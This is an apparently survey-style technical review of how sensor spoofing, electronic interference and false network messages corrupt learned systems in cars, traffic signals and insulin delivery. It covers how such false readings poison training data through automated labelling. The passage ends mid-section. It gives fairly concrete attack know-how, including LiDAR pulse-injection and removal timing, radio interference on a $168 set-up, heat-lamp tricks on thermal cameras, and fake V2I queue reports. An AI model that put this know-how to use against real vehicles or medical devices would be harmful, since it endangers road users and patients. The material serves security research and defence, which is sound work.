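# Corrupted sensor data in learning systems for vehicles, infrastructure and health monitoring

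## From sensor reading to learned decision

Automated cars, adaptive traffic signals, power grids and insulin pumps all depend on measurements. A sensor converts a physical quantity into a number, software uses the number to make a decision, and a machine carries out the decision, such as braking a car, changing a traffic light or delivering a dose of insulin. In many of these systems, at least one step between the number and the decision is now a learned model, a program whose parameters are fitted to recorded examples rather than set by a programmer.

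Every sensor has some noise, and designers allow for it. A corrupted reading differs from the true physical value by more than normal noise, because something broke or someone interfered. It can mislead the system that is running now, and if the operator keeps recordings for training, it can also end up among the examples the next model learns from.

### The live path

Sensor data leads to decisions in much the same way in vehicles, infrastructure and health monitoring. A physical quantity acts on a sensor, and electronics convert the response into a digital reading. The reading travels by wire or radio to a computer, which rarely uses it raw. Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the world. State estimation computes the most likely condition of a system from noisy measurements and a model of how the system behaves. A learned model or a set of written rules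 then picks an action, and motors, valves or lamps execute it.

Many estimators work by predicting and then correcting:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − predicted reading)

The term in brackets is the residual, the difference between a sensor's reading and the reading predicted from the estimate. The gain K sets how much weight a new reading gets. If K is 0.3 and a distance sensor suddenly reads 10 metres too low, the estimated distance drops by 3 metres in one step, and by more if the error persists.

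The stage at which sensor data is fused also affects how far an error spreads. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish early fusion of raw data, mid fusion of extracted features and late fusion of decisions. Early and mid fusion combine the sensor streams before any independent check, so a disturbance in one stream can affect the combined data. Late fusion keeps each sensor's decision separate, which makes the decisions easier to compare but loses some of what the sensors could achieve jointly.

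### One reading in three systems

A LiDAR unit measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds has made a 60-metre round trip from a surface 30 metres away. A false pulse that reaches the detector after 100 nanoseconds produces a point at 15 metres, with nothing in the calculation to show that it is false. Fixed code does this calculation and places the point in a 3D cloud around the car.

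From there on, the chain is mostly learned, at least in the robotaxi system that Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes. One neural network combines camera, LiDAR and radar inputs over time and outputs the objects around the car. A second, a vision-language model, interprets camera images of rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a trajectory, which a separate onboard layer checks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based too, although it tests plans against hard physical limits and traffic law. The decoder also produces signals for the check, so a phantom object could reach the check along with the plan, and braking hard for that object would not violate the physical limits.

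Sensors vary by manufacturer. Gupta and Passerone list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR on Tesla's cars, compared with 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars in Waymo's sixth-generation system. The final step converts the trajectory into throttle, steering and brake commands, traditionally using hand-written control rules. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri write in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that neural networks now frequently supplement or replace those rules.

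At a traffic signal, the reading is a count of waiting cars. It can come from road sensors or from V2I reports, which are messages that vehicles send to roadside infrastructure about, for example, their position or a queue. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation of a real intersection in Cologne to study a controller that relies on such reports. Every ten seconds, the controller receives sixteen numbers, which are the queue length and the waiting time at the head of the queue for each of eight lanes. Fixed code divides queue lengths by 40 and waiting times by 200 seconds, so six waiting cars become 0.15. Adding twenty fake cars would raise that to 0.65.

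A small neural network maps the sixteen numbers to one of eight signal phases. Saleh and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Because the list of phases is fixed and no phase gives green to conflicting streams of traffic, a false count can keep the wrong street waiting but cannot produce conflicting green lights.

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a worn sensor that estimates blood glucose every few minutes from fluid under the skin. Automated insulin delivery connects the monitor to a dosing algorithm and an insulin pump in a closed loop. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which the sensor transmits a value about every five minutes, the algorithm calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it.

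This loop often has no trained model at its centre. The open-source insulin algorithm OpenAPS, for example, consists of written rules. *GlucOS* (2024), a paper on safer insulin software, counts 1192 lines of JavaScript in OpenAPS's core dosing function, with 63 inputs and settings and 90 branch statements. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) classifies OpenAPS as a "classical" controller.

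Written rules don't protect the patient from a false value, because they compute a wrong dose from a wrong number. Dosing algorithms also use stored records and running estimates, such as how much insulin is still active in the body, so one false value can affect several later doses even without learning. *SAMD* (2026) gives an example of a learned version, a glucose management system in which a cloud-based machine-learning engine predicts the dose. *DiabAgent* (2026) goes further and connects an AI agent's decisions to the medical devices, so far only on virtual patients.

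### The training path

Operational data are the live readings that a deployed model acts on. Training data are recorded readings and labels that engineers use to fit a model's parameters. The same reading can be both at different times.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop known in the industry as a data flywheel. Software flags wrong predictions or wrong labels in the running system, and the flagged recordings go to an annotation system for relabeling. Engineers then retrain the model on the recordings with their new labels and install it in the vehicles again. Abbaspour and colleagues put Tesla's collection at more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026.

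Most driving is uneventful, so it matters a great deal which data is selected. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) proposes that the vehicle decide in real time what to record, instead of engineers sifting the logs afterwards. Tesla collects data when particular events occur and annotates it automatically, according to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026). At Waymo, a model called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs. The company then generates better alternative behaviour to train on, tests the fix in simulation, and releases the new version only after a safety review.

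When a reading is corrupted, this kind of selection can help or harm the next model, depending on how the recording is labelled. If the phantom point at 15 metres makes the car brake on an empty road, the recording probably has a better chance than an ordinary one of entering the training set, because the triggers are designed to catch such events. If a human or a program correctly marks the road as empty, training on the example should make the next model less prone to such stops. If the labelling program works from the same LiDAR points and marks a vehicle, the next model learns the error. Simulation may not expose it, particularly if the simulated scene starts from the same mistaken label.

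The Cologne traffic controller has no such loop. Saleh and colleagues trained it and then froze it. Its reward for each interval was the fall in total waiting time W and total queue length Q:

reward = (W before − W now) / 200 + (Q before − Q now) / 40

The researchers computed both from the true simulated traffic, not the reports. If a city retrained its controller on street data that came only from V2I reports, it would lose that safeguard, and phantom cars would distort the reward as well as the input.

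OpenAPS has no trained model that false glucose readings could corrupt, and its 1192 lines of code do not change in response to them. However, some of its settings are specific to the patient. If someone adjusts these using past glucose records, false readings in those records can still affect later decisions to a limited extent.

### Faults, attacks and poisoning

Faults are unintended failures, unlike attacks, which are deliberate. Niu and Lam list signal dropouts, miscalibration and early sensor failure among the faults of glucose monitors, along with the weakened signal caused by pressure when a patient sleeps on the sensor.

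Spoofing means sending a sensor a false physical signal, such as laser pulses or radio waves, that it registers as real. False data injection means altering or inventing readings after measurement, in the device or on the network. The distinction matters for defence because cryptographic protection of a radio link can stop an outsider from changing a glucose value on its way to the pump, but it does nothing about a LiDAR return that was false when it reached the detector. Usage varies in the medical literature. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026), a set of tests for attacks on bedside monitors, uses "spoofing" for injected values outside a plausible range.

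Both techniques target operational data. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives attacks on training data their own terms. Data poisoning corrupts training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Evasion changes a trained model's inputs to obtain a wrong output. In a backdoor attack, poisoning plants a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears, which can be an input, an object or a manoeuvre. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, though they add that someone who controls the training code can also plant one.

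*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and vehicles, likewise separates sensor attacks from backdoors and from adversarial inputs, which are inputs with small changes crafted to cause an error. A sticker on a stop sign is an adversarial input rather than a sensor attack, because the camera records the sticker accurately even when the model misclassifies the sign.

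### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

The NIST taxonomy describes attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, a black-box attacker has little or none, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Gupta and Passerone divide access into physical access to the surroundings or the sensor, remote access to signals and messages, and privileged access to stored data, software or model parameters.

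| Sector | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Make the car react to an object that is not there | How the LiDAR times its pulses | A calibrated laser aimed at the sensor | Gupta and Passerone |
| Traffic signal | Delay other streets, or shorten the wait on the attacker's own | Traffic on one approach and the phases the signal displays; nothing about the model's parameters | A channel for V2I reports from that approach | Saleh and colleagues |
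| Insulin delivery | Cause a wrong dose | The radio protocol between the devices | Radio range of the patient | Niu and Lam |

All three examples attack the live path, and none requires a break-in at the manufacturer. Gupta and Passerone conclude that poisoning generally requires privileged access to a data or model pipeline, whereas attacks on inputs can require as little as a line of sight.

That ranking holds for an attacker who has to get into the data store. A fleet that logs its own driving may give an attacker an easier way in, because a false signal staged in front of passing cars also ends up in their recordings. Gupta and Passerone themselves mention interfering with data during collection as a way to poison it. The method is still uncertain, because the attacker controls neither which recordings are selected nor how they are labeled.

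### Why faults belong with attacks

Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental flaws out of their taxonomy, which is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks but hard to maintain in physical systems. A model computes its output from its inputs, so if a loose electrode and an intruder produce the same numbers, the model produces the same output and the patient faces the same danger.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins model each monitor channel's reading as x = f(S, noise), where S is the patient's true state. A real deterioration changes S, and therefore x. An attack or a detached sensor sets x directly without changing S, so the two have the same structure in this model. Disagreement between channels may show that a measurement is wrong, but not whether someone intended it, and an attacker who alters all the channels consistently removes even that clue. The researchers trained six general-purpose anomaly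 detectors on normal heart and pulse recordings. Four of the six flagged recordings with sensor artefacts or monitor false alarms more often than ordinary ones. A nurse who sees such a flag can tell that the signal is unusual, but not why.

The insulin testbed in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* uses a single fault-injection engine to simulate accidental faults, human errors and malicious attacks. Gupta and Passerone point out that in vehicles, a gradual shift in the data can also degrade a model in ways that resemble deliberate tampering.

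Real attacks on the readings of connected medical devices are uncommon, and staging them in a clinic would be unsafe, so Ugwuabonyi and Perkins inject attacks into old recordings. For insulin systems, Niu and Lam cite experiments that delivered potentially lethal commands over unencrypted radio from at least 20 metres away, a 2019 warning from the US Food and Drug Administration, and several product recalls. This evidence establishes that an attack is possible but gives little indication of how often patients are harmed. Gupta and Passerone cite two crashes as failures of automated driving: a fatal one in Florida with a Tesla on Autopilot, and a collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Neither involved an attacker. Both were failures to interpret a scene more than corrupted readings in the strict sense, but they show what can happen when a vehicle acts on a wrong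 picture of the road.

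## How sensors are made to report false values

A reading can go wrong at any point before it reaches the model. An attacker can send the sensor a false physical signal, disturb its electronics, exploit the software that turns the raw signal into a reading, or change the message that carries the reading to the computer. A worn or badly calibrated part can cause the same errors without an attack. The entry point largely determines how close an attacker must get and which defences work.

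### False laser pulses

A LiDAR calculates the distance to a point as d = c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time of the pulse. It determines the point's direction from where the laser was aimed at that moment. The receiver accepts a pulse from another source as an echo if the pulse has the right wavelength, is strong enough and arrives during the receiver's detection window.

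In the simplest attack, a device picks up the LiDAR's own pulse and sends one back. If the device is *a* metres away and adds a delay δ, the false point appears at

d = a + c × δ / 2

An attacker who waits for a LiDAR's pulse before firing one back cannot make a false object appear nearer than the attacker. To create a nearer object, the attacker has to fire before the LiDAR's pulse arrives, which requires predicting when the LiDAR will fire next. Older rotating models fire in a fixed pattern, so this is possible. The attacker can then choose a delay for each pulse and build up a shape point by point.

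False pulses can also remove a real object. One method makes the object's points appear so close to the sensor that the LiDAR discards them, since most LiDAR models ignore echoes from within a minimum distance. The attacker must again predict when the LiDAR will fire. High-frequency removal avoids this by firing more often than the LiDAR does, so that a false pulse interferes with every measurement. Each real point then moves to a random distance along its line of sight, between zero and c / (2f), where c is the speed of light and f is the number of attack pulses per second. At a million pulses per second, the upper limit is 150 metres. Some points land outside the sensor's working range and vanish. The rest scatter and no longer form a cluster that the detector can recognise as, for example, a person.

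### Nine commercial LiDARs

Early LiDAR spoofing research relied almost entirely on one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) examined nine models, three first-generation and six newer. With better optics, the researchers injected more than 6,000 false points into the VLP-16, compared with about 4,000 in the best earlier work. Imitating a car close ahead takes only about 2,000 points, so an attacker could inject a realistic car without finding a weakness in the detector. The injected points were off by about 10 centimetres within a single frame, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between frames.

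Results from the VLP-16 generalized poorly to other sensors. It was the only one of the seven models in the detailed injection tests on which the team could produce a shape of their choice. Another Velodyne, the VLP-32c, fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. The newer models vary the timing or pattern of their pulses, which prevents an attacker from predicting them.

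High-frequency removal worked on a much wider range of sensors. Within the attacked area, it removed 78% of the points on the VLP-16, 80% on the Livox Horizon and 91% on Intel's L515. It removed only 2% on the Hesai XT32, which checks the pattern of its pulses. The Ouster OS1-32 lost only 28 points because the researchers had no laser to match its unusual wavelength. Outdoors, the attack hid five real cars from the detector of Apollo, an open-source driving system, for more than ten seconds. The study's attack distances did not exceed 10 metres.

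### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Manufacturers vary LiDAR pulses mainly to stop neighbouring units interfering with each other, and any security is a by-product. Timing randomisation changes the interval between pulses, so an attacker has to guess when the next one will fire. A guess that is wrong by 100 nanoseconds misplaces the false point by 15 metres. Sato and colleagues found that the randomisation could displace a point by up to 45 metres on the Livox Horizon, but by only about 5 metres on the Robosense Helios.

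To test the effect on detectors, the researchers inserted fake cars with such errors into a recorded street scene. A PointPillars detector trained on KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings, reported the fake car every time without randomisation and 30% of the time, on average, with it. The same design trained on another set, nuScenes, still reported the car every time with randomisation. It also reported a car when only ten of the car's points remained, so its training had evidently made it very prone to detecting cars. How much protection the hardware gives therefore depends partly on the model's training data.

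Randomised timing remains a good defence against injection. The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) uses false points to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position, and it works only if the attacker knows the scan pattern. The paper recommends LiDARs with randomised pulses as a countermeasure. Randomisation is much less effective against removal, because an attacker can flood the sensor with pulses without predicting its timing.

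Pulse fingerprinting is a stronger obstacle. The LiDAR sends its pulses in pairs and accepts only echoes with the same interval between them. A flood of false pulses will sometimes match by chance. If the receiver tolerates a timing error of Tα and the attack pulses are TA apart, the ideal success rate is

success rate = min(1, Tα / TA)

Later experiments put the XT32's tolerance at about 42 nanoseconds. Pulses one microsecond apart should therefore succeed at most about 4% of the time, consistent with the 2% in the nine-LiDAR study. By the same formula, pulses that come fast enough will always match, which is a weakness of the scheme.

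### Removal at 60 km/h

The attacking laser's pulses must be stronger than the real echoes, but firing faster overheats the laser and weakens them. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues avoided this by firing only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. The attacker needs to know the scan's timing only roughly and doesn't have to predict individual pulses. At short range, within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, the method removed all the points on the Hesai AT128 and 96% on the XT32. Ordinary high-frequency removal never removed more than about 20%.

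The team then took the equipment to a private test road. A car with a LiDAR on its roof approached at up to 60 km/h while the attack device stood beside the lane, up to 110 metres away. A pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 metres from the device. Aiming is the hard part at this distance, because a one-degree error misses by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres. A conventional camera had failed to locate the LiDAR even from 10 metres away, so the team used an infrared camera that picks up the LiDAR's own laser light. They also widened the beam to allow for small aiming errors.

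The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian. In the attack tests, the car was travelling at 60 km/h. The Horizon randomises its timing, and the AT128 uses fingerprinting.

| Car's distance from pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
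| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

For the Horizon, the effect is clear down to 20 metres, the distance a car needs to brake from 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. For the AT128, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at 20 to 30 metres with or without an attack, so the 50% figure at that range is not evidence that the attack worked. The AT128 results are convincing only at 50 metres and beyond. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline at closer range mainly to their receiver, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's light and so did not trigger the attack.

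Speed made little difference, but the road was straight and flat, the team knew the height of the LiDAR, and a human was driving. When self-driving software controlled the car, the test ran at 5 km/h. The researchers also injected a false wall at 60 km/h, with about 1,000 points at 20 to 30 metres, but they used the VLP-32c, which has a predictable scan.

### Can a LiDAR reject the false pulses?

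A longer or more complicated fingerprint would be harder to match, but extra pulses put more laser power into people's eyes or shorten the sensor's range. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, kept to two pulses and randomised their relative strength as well as the interval. Their design accepts an echo only if

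|measured interval − sent interval| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the permitted errors. The ratio survives the journey because both pulses hit the same surface and weaken by the same factor. If the LiDAR sends pulses with strengths 5 and 3 and a thousandth of each returns, the ratio is still 5 to 3. An attacker now has to match two random quantities at once.

With a pedestrian 40 metres away, the check preserved 73% of the measurements during a high-frequency removal attack, compared with none without it. Nonaka and colleagues tested the idea rather than a finished sensor. They scanned an indoor scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. They did not try the adaptive attack from the road tests, and they note that relaying the LiDAR's own pulses would require a different defence.

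Another approach tries to recover the real echo afterwards. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) proposes rebuilding the point cloud from the full received signal instead of the distances the LiDAR has already extracted. According to the paper, existing defences, including timing randomisation and fingerprinting, are insufficient to prevent failures such as missing a pedestrian.

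### Satellite positioning, radar and motion sensors

A satellite receiver also depends on timing, because it compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites to calculate its position and the error of its own clock. An attacker with a radio transmitter can send imitation signals that are stronger than the genuine ones, which are very weak when they reach the ground. If all the imitations arrive one microsecond late, the receiver attributes the delay to its clock, so it gets the time wrong but still calculates the right position. To change the calculated position, the attacker has to delay the signals by different amounts. A sudden jump is fairly easy to spot, so a careful attacker starts with a calculated position near the true one and shifts it gradually. Digital signatures on the satellites' messages stop an attacker from forging new ones, but not necessarily from replaying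 genuine ones with a short delay.

Most automotive radars send a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily, and measure how far the frequency of the echo lags behind. The distance is

d = c × Δf / (2S)

where Δf is the frequency difference and S is how fast the chirp rises. If S is 30 megahertz per microsecond, changing a returned signal by one megahertz moves the apparent object by 5 metres. The attacker needs a transmitter in the radar's view that follows its chirps closely, and random variation between chirps makes that harder. A false object's speed must also agree with its changing distance. Among the attacks on other vehicle sensors that Sato and colleagues cite is a low-cost distance-spoofing attack on this type of radar from 2019.

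Sound can make motion sensors report false movement. Many accelerometers contain a tiny mass on springs, and a tone at the right pitch makes the mass vibrate as if the device were moving. Sampling can turn this fast vibration into a slow, plausible movement. For example, a sensor that takes 1,000 samples per second records a vibration of 5,001 cycles per second as one cycle per second, which looks like gentle rocking. An attacker needs a loud speaker nearby and the right pitch for that model of sensor. Filters that remove fast vibrations before sampling greatly reduce the effect, as does a casing that blocks sound.

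### Interference in the electronics

The wires and circuit tracks inside a sensor can act as antennas. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) directed radio-frequency interference at five commercial LiDARs. The interference could shift points slightly, remove them, create new ones or shut the LiDAR down.

Small shifts in measured distance occur when interference distorts the electrical pulse from a real echo and moves its peak. Jin and colleagues counted average shifts below 2 centimetres as no effect, because that is the sensor's normal accuracy. In simulation, five detectors kept more than 92% of their usual precision with errors of up to 10 centimetres. Stronger interference can overwhelm the receiving circuit so that it registers no echo.

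The same interference can also make the LiDAR discard good data. LiDARs monitor their own temperature, voltage and motor speed, and respond to minor faults by reducing performance and to serious ones by shutting down. Under interference, the VLP-16's temperature reading, normally about 40°C, swung between −200°C and 150°C, and points disappeared. In the shutdown attack, the recorded motor speed fell from 600 to 19 revolutions per minute. A false signal from the component that measures rotation probably caused this drop, as interference had disturbed a component of the same type in a separate test. After the interference stopped, the LiDAR stayed off until someone restarted it.

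Removal worked on all five models, completely on two and partly on three. Four of the five randomise their timing and three also encode their pulses. Neither feature offers much protection, because the interference enters behind the light detector, where the timing and encoding of the light no longer matter. Only two of the older models shut down.

Distance is the main limit on the attack. Shutting down the LiDAR required an antenna 30 to 50 centimetres away, but the team hid a parked car from a detector at up to 5.5 metres. Aim hardly mattered, since at one metre the attack still worked with the antenna pointed 35 degrees to the side. When the target vehicle was moving at less than 10 km/h, the attack succeeded in 87% of frames when launched from a following car and 84% when launched from the roadside. The original equipment cost more than $50,000, but a $168 set-up reproduced every effect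 except creating points on the VLP-16. Shielding and filtering would help, at some cost. The researchers did not test a commercial automated vehicle, whose other sensors might compensate.

### Heat and image processing in thermal cameras

An attacker who replaces a sensor's software can make the sensor output anything, but replacing the software takes physical access, a compromised update or a supplier's help. Thermal cameras can be made to produce false images even with their original software. These cameras measure infrared radiation from warm objects, which helps vehicles find people at night and in fog. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified three flaws in how thermal cameras form and process images, and exploited them with a $20 heat lamp.

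One flaw arises when the camera compresses a wide range of temperatures into 256 levels of brightness. Normally the software boosts contrast unevenly so that faint objects remain visible. If the temperatures in the scene vary enough, however, the adjustment becomes a simple rescaling:

brightness = α × (I − I min) / (I max − I min) × 255

Here I is a pixel's original intensity, I min and I max are the lowest and highest intensities in the image, and α was about 0.83 for one camera. A pedestrian whose intensity is halfway between the two gets a brightness of about 106. If a hot lamp makes the range ten times wider, the pedestrian's brightness drops to about 11. In the laboratory, a lamp at 240°C reduced a pedestrian's brightness by 91% from 2 metres away and by 50% from 20 metres. The conditions for this flaw are common even without an attacker, and at a typical setting they were present in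 between 19% and 61% of the images in three public collections.

Calibration can also make a thermal camera report false values. Each pixel drifts as the camera warms up, so the software recalculates a correction every few minutes from a running average of recent images. If something hot is in view at that moment, the software counts part of its heat as drift. Once the object has gone, the correction leaves a dark mark in its place until the next calibration. A lamp with a human-shaped mask can leave a false pedestrian in the image for minutes, and direct sunlight can also leave marks. In the bench tests, the lamp was 50 centimetres from the camera for up to 30 seconds, so a passing vehicle would be much harder to affect than one waiting at a traffic light.

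The third flaw occurs when radiation from a strong heat source reflects inside the lens and appears as a ghost on the opposite side of the image centre. In ordinary cameras such ghosts tend to take the shape of the lens opening, but in thermal cameras they keep the shape of the source, so a person-shaped source produces a person-shaped ghost.

In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, Bhupathiraju and colleagues made detectors miss pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and report false obstacles in up to 91%. The brightness flaw caused a 50% loss of detection precision, which they cut to 4% by correcting the image processing in software, without new hardware.

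### False messages and wrong times

False data injection requires access to the device or network, but the attacker does not have to imitate the light, heat or radio echoes that a sensor measures. The attacker can send any value the message format allows, such as an altered glucose reading or a vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) report of a traffic queue that does not exist. Cryptographic authentication does not stop an attacker who controls a legitimate device or its keys.

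A reading can also mislead if its timestamp is wrong. The protocol that synchronises clocks on many in-car networks has no built-in authentication, so an intruder may be able to pass off old data as current. A car at 60 km/h travels 8.3 metres in half a second. If its LiDAR data is half a second old, every stationary object ahead appears 8.3 metres further away than it is, although each distance was correct when measured.

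### Defects and drift

A simple model covers the ordinary faults of many sensors:

reading = gain × true value + offset + noise

Ageing, temperature and dirt can change a sensor's gain or offset. A break or a loose connection usually causes an obvious jump, which self-monitoring can catch. Slow drift is harder to catch. An offset that grows by one centimetre a day never causes a suspicious jump, but after a month the sensor is 30 centimetres out. The remedy is to recalibrate the sensor against a known value. The thermal cameras recalibrated every few minutes, but against a scene that happened to contain a lamp or the sun.

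The table compares the conditions of the main tests. "Bench" includes stationary tests outdoors.

| Sensor | False output | Attacker's distance and access | Type of test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR, first-generation and newer models | False shapes on the VLP-16; scattered or missing points on most models | Up to 10 m, with a laser in line of sight | Bench, plus simulated effects on detectors | Sato and colleagues, nine-LiDAR study |
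| LiDAR with randomised timing | Missing pedestrian | Up to 110 m, with a laser in line of sight | Moving car at up to 60 km/h, human driver | Sato and colleagues, road tests |
| LiDAR with fingerprinting | Missing pedestrian | Up to 110 m, plus rough knowledge of the scan's timing | Moving car at up to 60 km/h, human driver | Sato and colleagues, road tests |
| LiDAR electronics | Shifted, missing or invented points; shutdown | Up to 5.5 m to hide a car, 30–50 cm for shutdown; radio antenna, no contact | Bench, simulation, and a moving vehicle below 10 km/h for hiding a car | Jin and colleagues |
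| Thermal camera | Missing pedestrian or false obstacle | 0.5–20 m on the bench, with a heat source in view | Bench, altered recordings and a moving vehicle at up to 40 km/h | Bhupathiraju and colleagues |

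## How false readings enter training data and change a model

A spoofed LiDAR pulse misleads a frozen model only while the attack lasts. *MOBA* (2025), a paper on attacks against LiDAR-based detectors, classes LiDAR spoofing as an attack that does not alter the model. But spoofing can alter the model if someone saves the false readings and trains on them. Before the next release, a recording goes through selection, labelling, augmentation, training and testing. Engineers could catch a false reading at any of these steps, but many of their checks compare the recording with other recordings or with a model's output, and few compare it with the physical scene.

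### Logging and selection

A vehicle normally logs sensor data after the sensors have processed it. For a LiDAR, the log contains points but not the shape and timing of the light pulses, which might have exposed a false echo. Compression can remove more. Abbaspour and colleagues note that lossy compression discards details that seem redundant, which is acceptable if the features needed for training survive. Those features do not include traces of tampering, so the traces may be lost.

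Selection software then looks for clips that fill gaps in the dataset, improve weak classes or differ from what the dataset already contains. Hard braking for an object that isn't there draws attention to a clip. But if a pedestrian is hidden from the LiDAR and the car passes without incident, nothing flags the clip, and it can enter the dataset as ordinary driving with a person missing from the point cloud.

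### Labels from the same deceived sensor

Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so models do much of it. Abbaspour and colleagues describe offboard labelling models, which run outside the vehicle and mark 3D objects, lanes, traffic lights, signs and free space in camera and LiDAR recordings. These models can be much larger than the one in the vehicle, but the extra size does little to correct false input. If a false LiDAR recording contains 2,000 points in the shape of a car, a better detector is more likely to label a car that isn't there.

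Training then fits the driving model f to the labels from the labelling model g. For recordings x, it minimises

training loss = average of loss(f(x), g(x))

This expression does not include the true state of the road. If f and g both report the phantom car, the loss on that recording is close to zero, so training does little to correct the error. If engineers also use g to label the test set, the test counts the shared error as correct. A camera that clearly shows an empty road or a human reviewer can correct the label if the labelling system gives their evidence enough weight.

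Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, has a closely related weakness. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes the usual method as guessing a label for each unlabelled example and training on the guesses. Its attack needed control of 0.1% of the unlabelled data. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) adds that the lack of detailed human review increases the opportunity for attacks.

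Checking only a sample of the labels can also miss errors. Suppose 18 clips in a large batch contain a phantom that the labelling model has marked as a vehicle, and reviewers check a random 5% of all clips. The chance that they see none of the 18 is 0.95^18, or about 40%. If they find one, they still have to recognise it as part of a pattern and search for the rest.

*Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) reports that human annotators and model-assisted tools both often fail to label distant or partly hidden objects. Its correction method handled false labels more easily than missing ones. This suggests that when corrupted readings enter a dataset, it is easier to remove an object that was never there than to restore a pedestrian the sensor missed.

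An automatic label checker that relies on existing labels is least dependable when many of those labels are wrong. The method in *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) spreads existing labels among similar-looking objects and treats disagreements as possible errors. Among the four datasets tested, it did best on Cityscapes, which has few label errors, and worst on KITTI, where the original and corrected labels differ considerably. According to the paper, the method inherits a bias when the two diverge.

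A wrong correction can spread further than the clip it came from. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a training system from the carmaker Xiaomi, repeats the following steps, where k numbers the rounds:

new labels(k) = annotate(select(failures(k)))

dataset(k+1) = merge(dataset(k), new labels(k))

model(k+1) = update(model(k), using new labels(k) and a sample of dataset(k))

The merge replaces old labels with revised ones, and the sample of older data excludes the replaced labels. This thoroughly removes an error when the revision is right, but it removes the correct label just as thoroughly when the revision is wrong. Corrections also update the annotation system, so a mistaken one could affect how it labels later clips. As a safeguard, Xiaomi has experts correct and verify the labels, which works as long as they have evidence besides the sensor's false readings.

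Forecasting models often need no labeller, because a later reading supplies the correct answer. A model that predicts a patient's glucose half an hour ahead can use the monitor's reading half an hour later as the correct answer, and a model of electricity demand can use the next day's meter data. If the sensor reads 20% low throughout, the inputs and the answers share the same error, so the model can score well in testing even though its forecasts are 20% too low.

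### Augmentation as a cleaner

Augmentation enlarges a dataset by altering existing examples, such as by rotating or scaling them, or by generating new ones. If an example shows a car that was not there, ten rotated copies of it add ten more false examples. However, generated examples can arguably clean a dataset, because a generative model tends to reproduce the most common features of its training data. If most of that data is sound, rare corruptions should become rarer.

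In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks* (2026), Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues tested this on 3D point clouds. They trained a classifier on 3,000 files to tell two kinds of object apart and tested it on another 600, with the files split equally between the classes. To poison one class, they deleted a random half of the points in some of its training files and left the labels unchanged. They varied the poisoning rate from 0 to 40% and kept the test files clean.

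In one version of the experiment, the classifier trained on the original files. In the other, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, trained on the partly poisoned class. The classifier then trained on the GAN's shapes for that class. Both of the classifier's training sets were the same size.

The researchers measured damage as the increase in missed objects divided by all 600 test files. Only the 300 files in the poisoned class could count as missed, so the table also gives the approximate number of files for each percentage.

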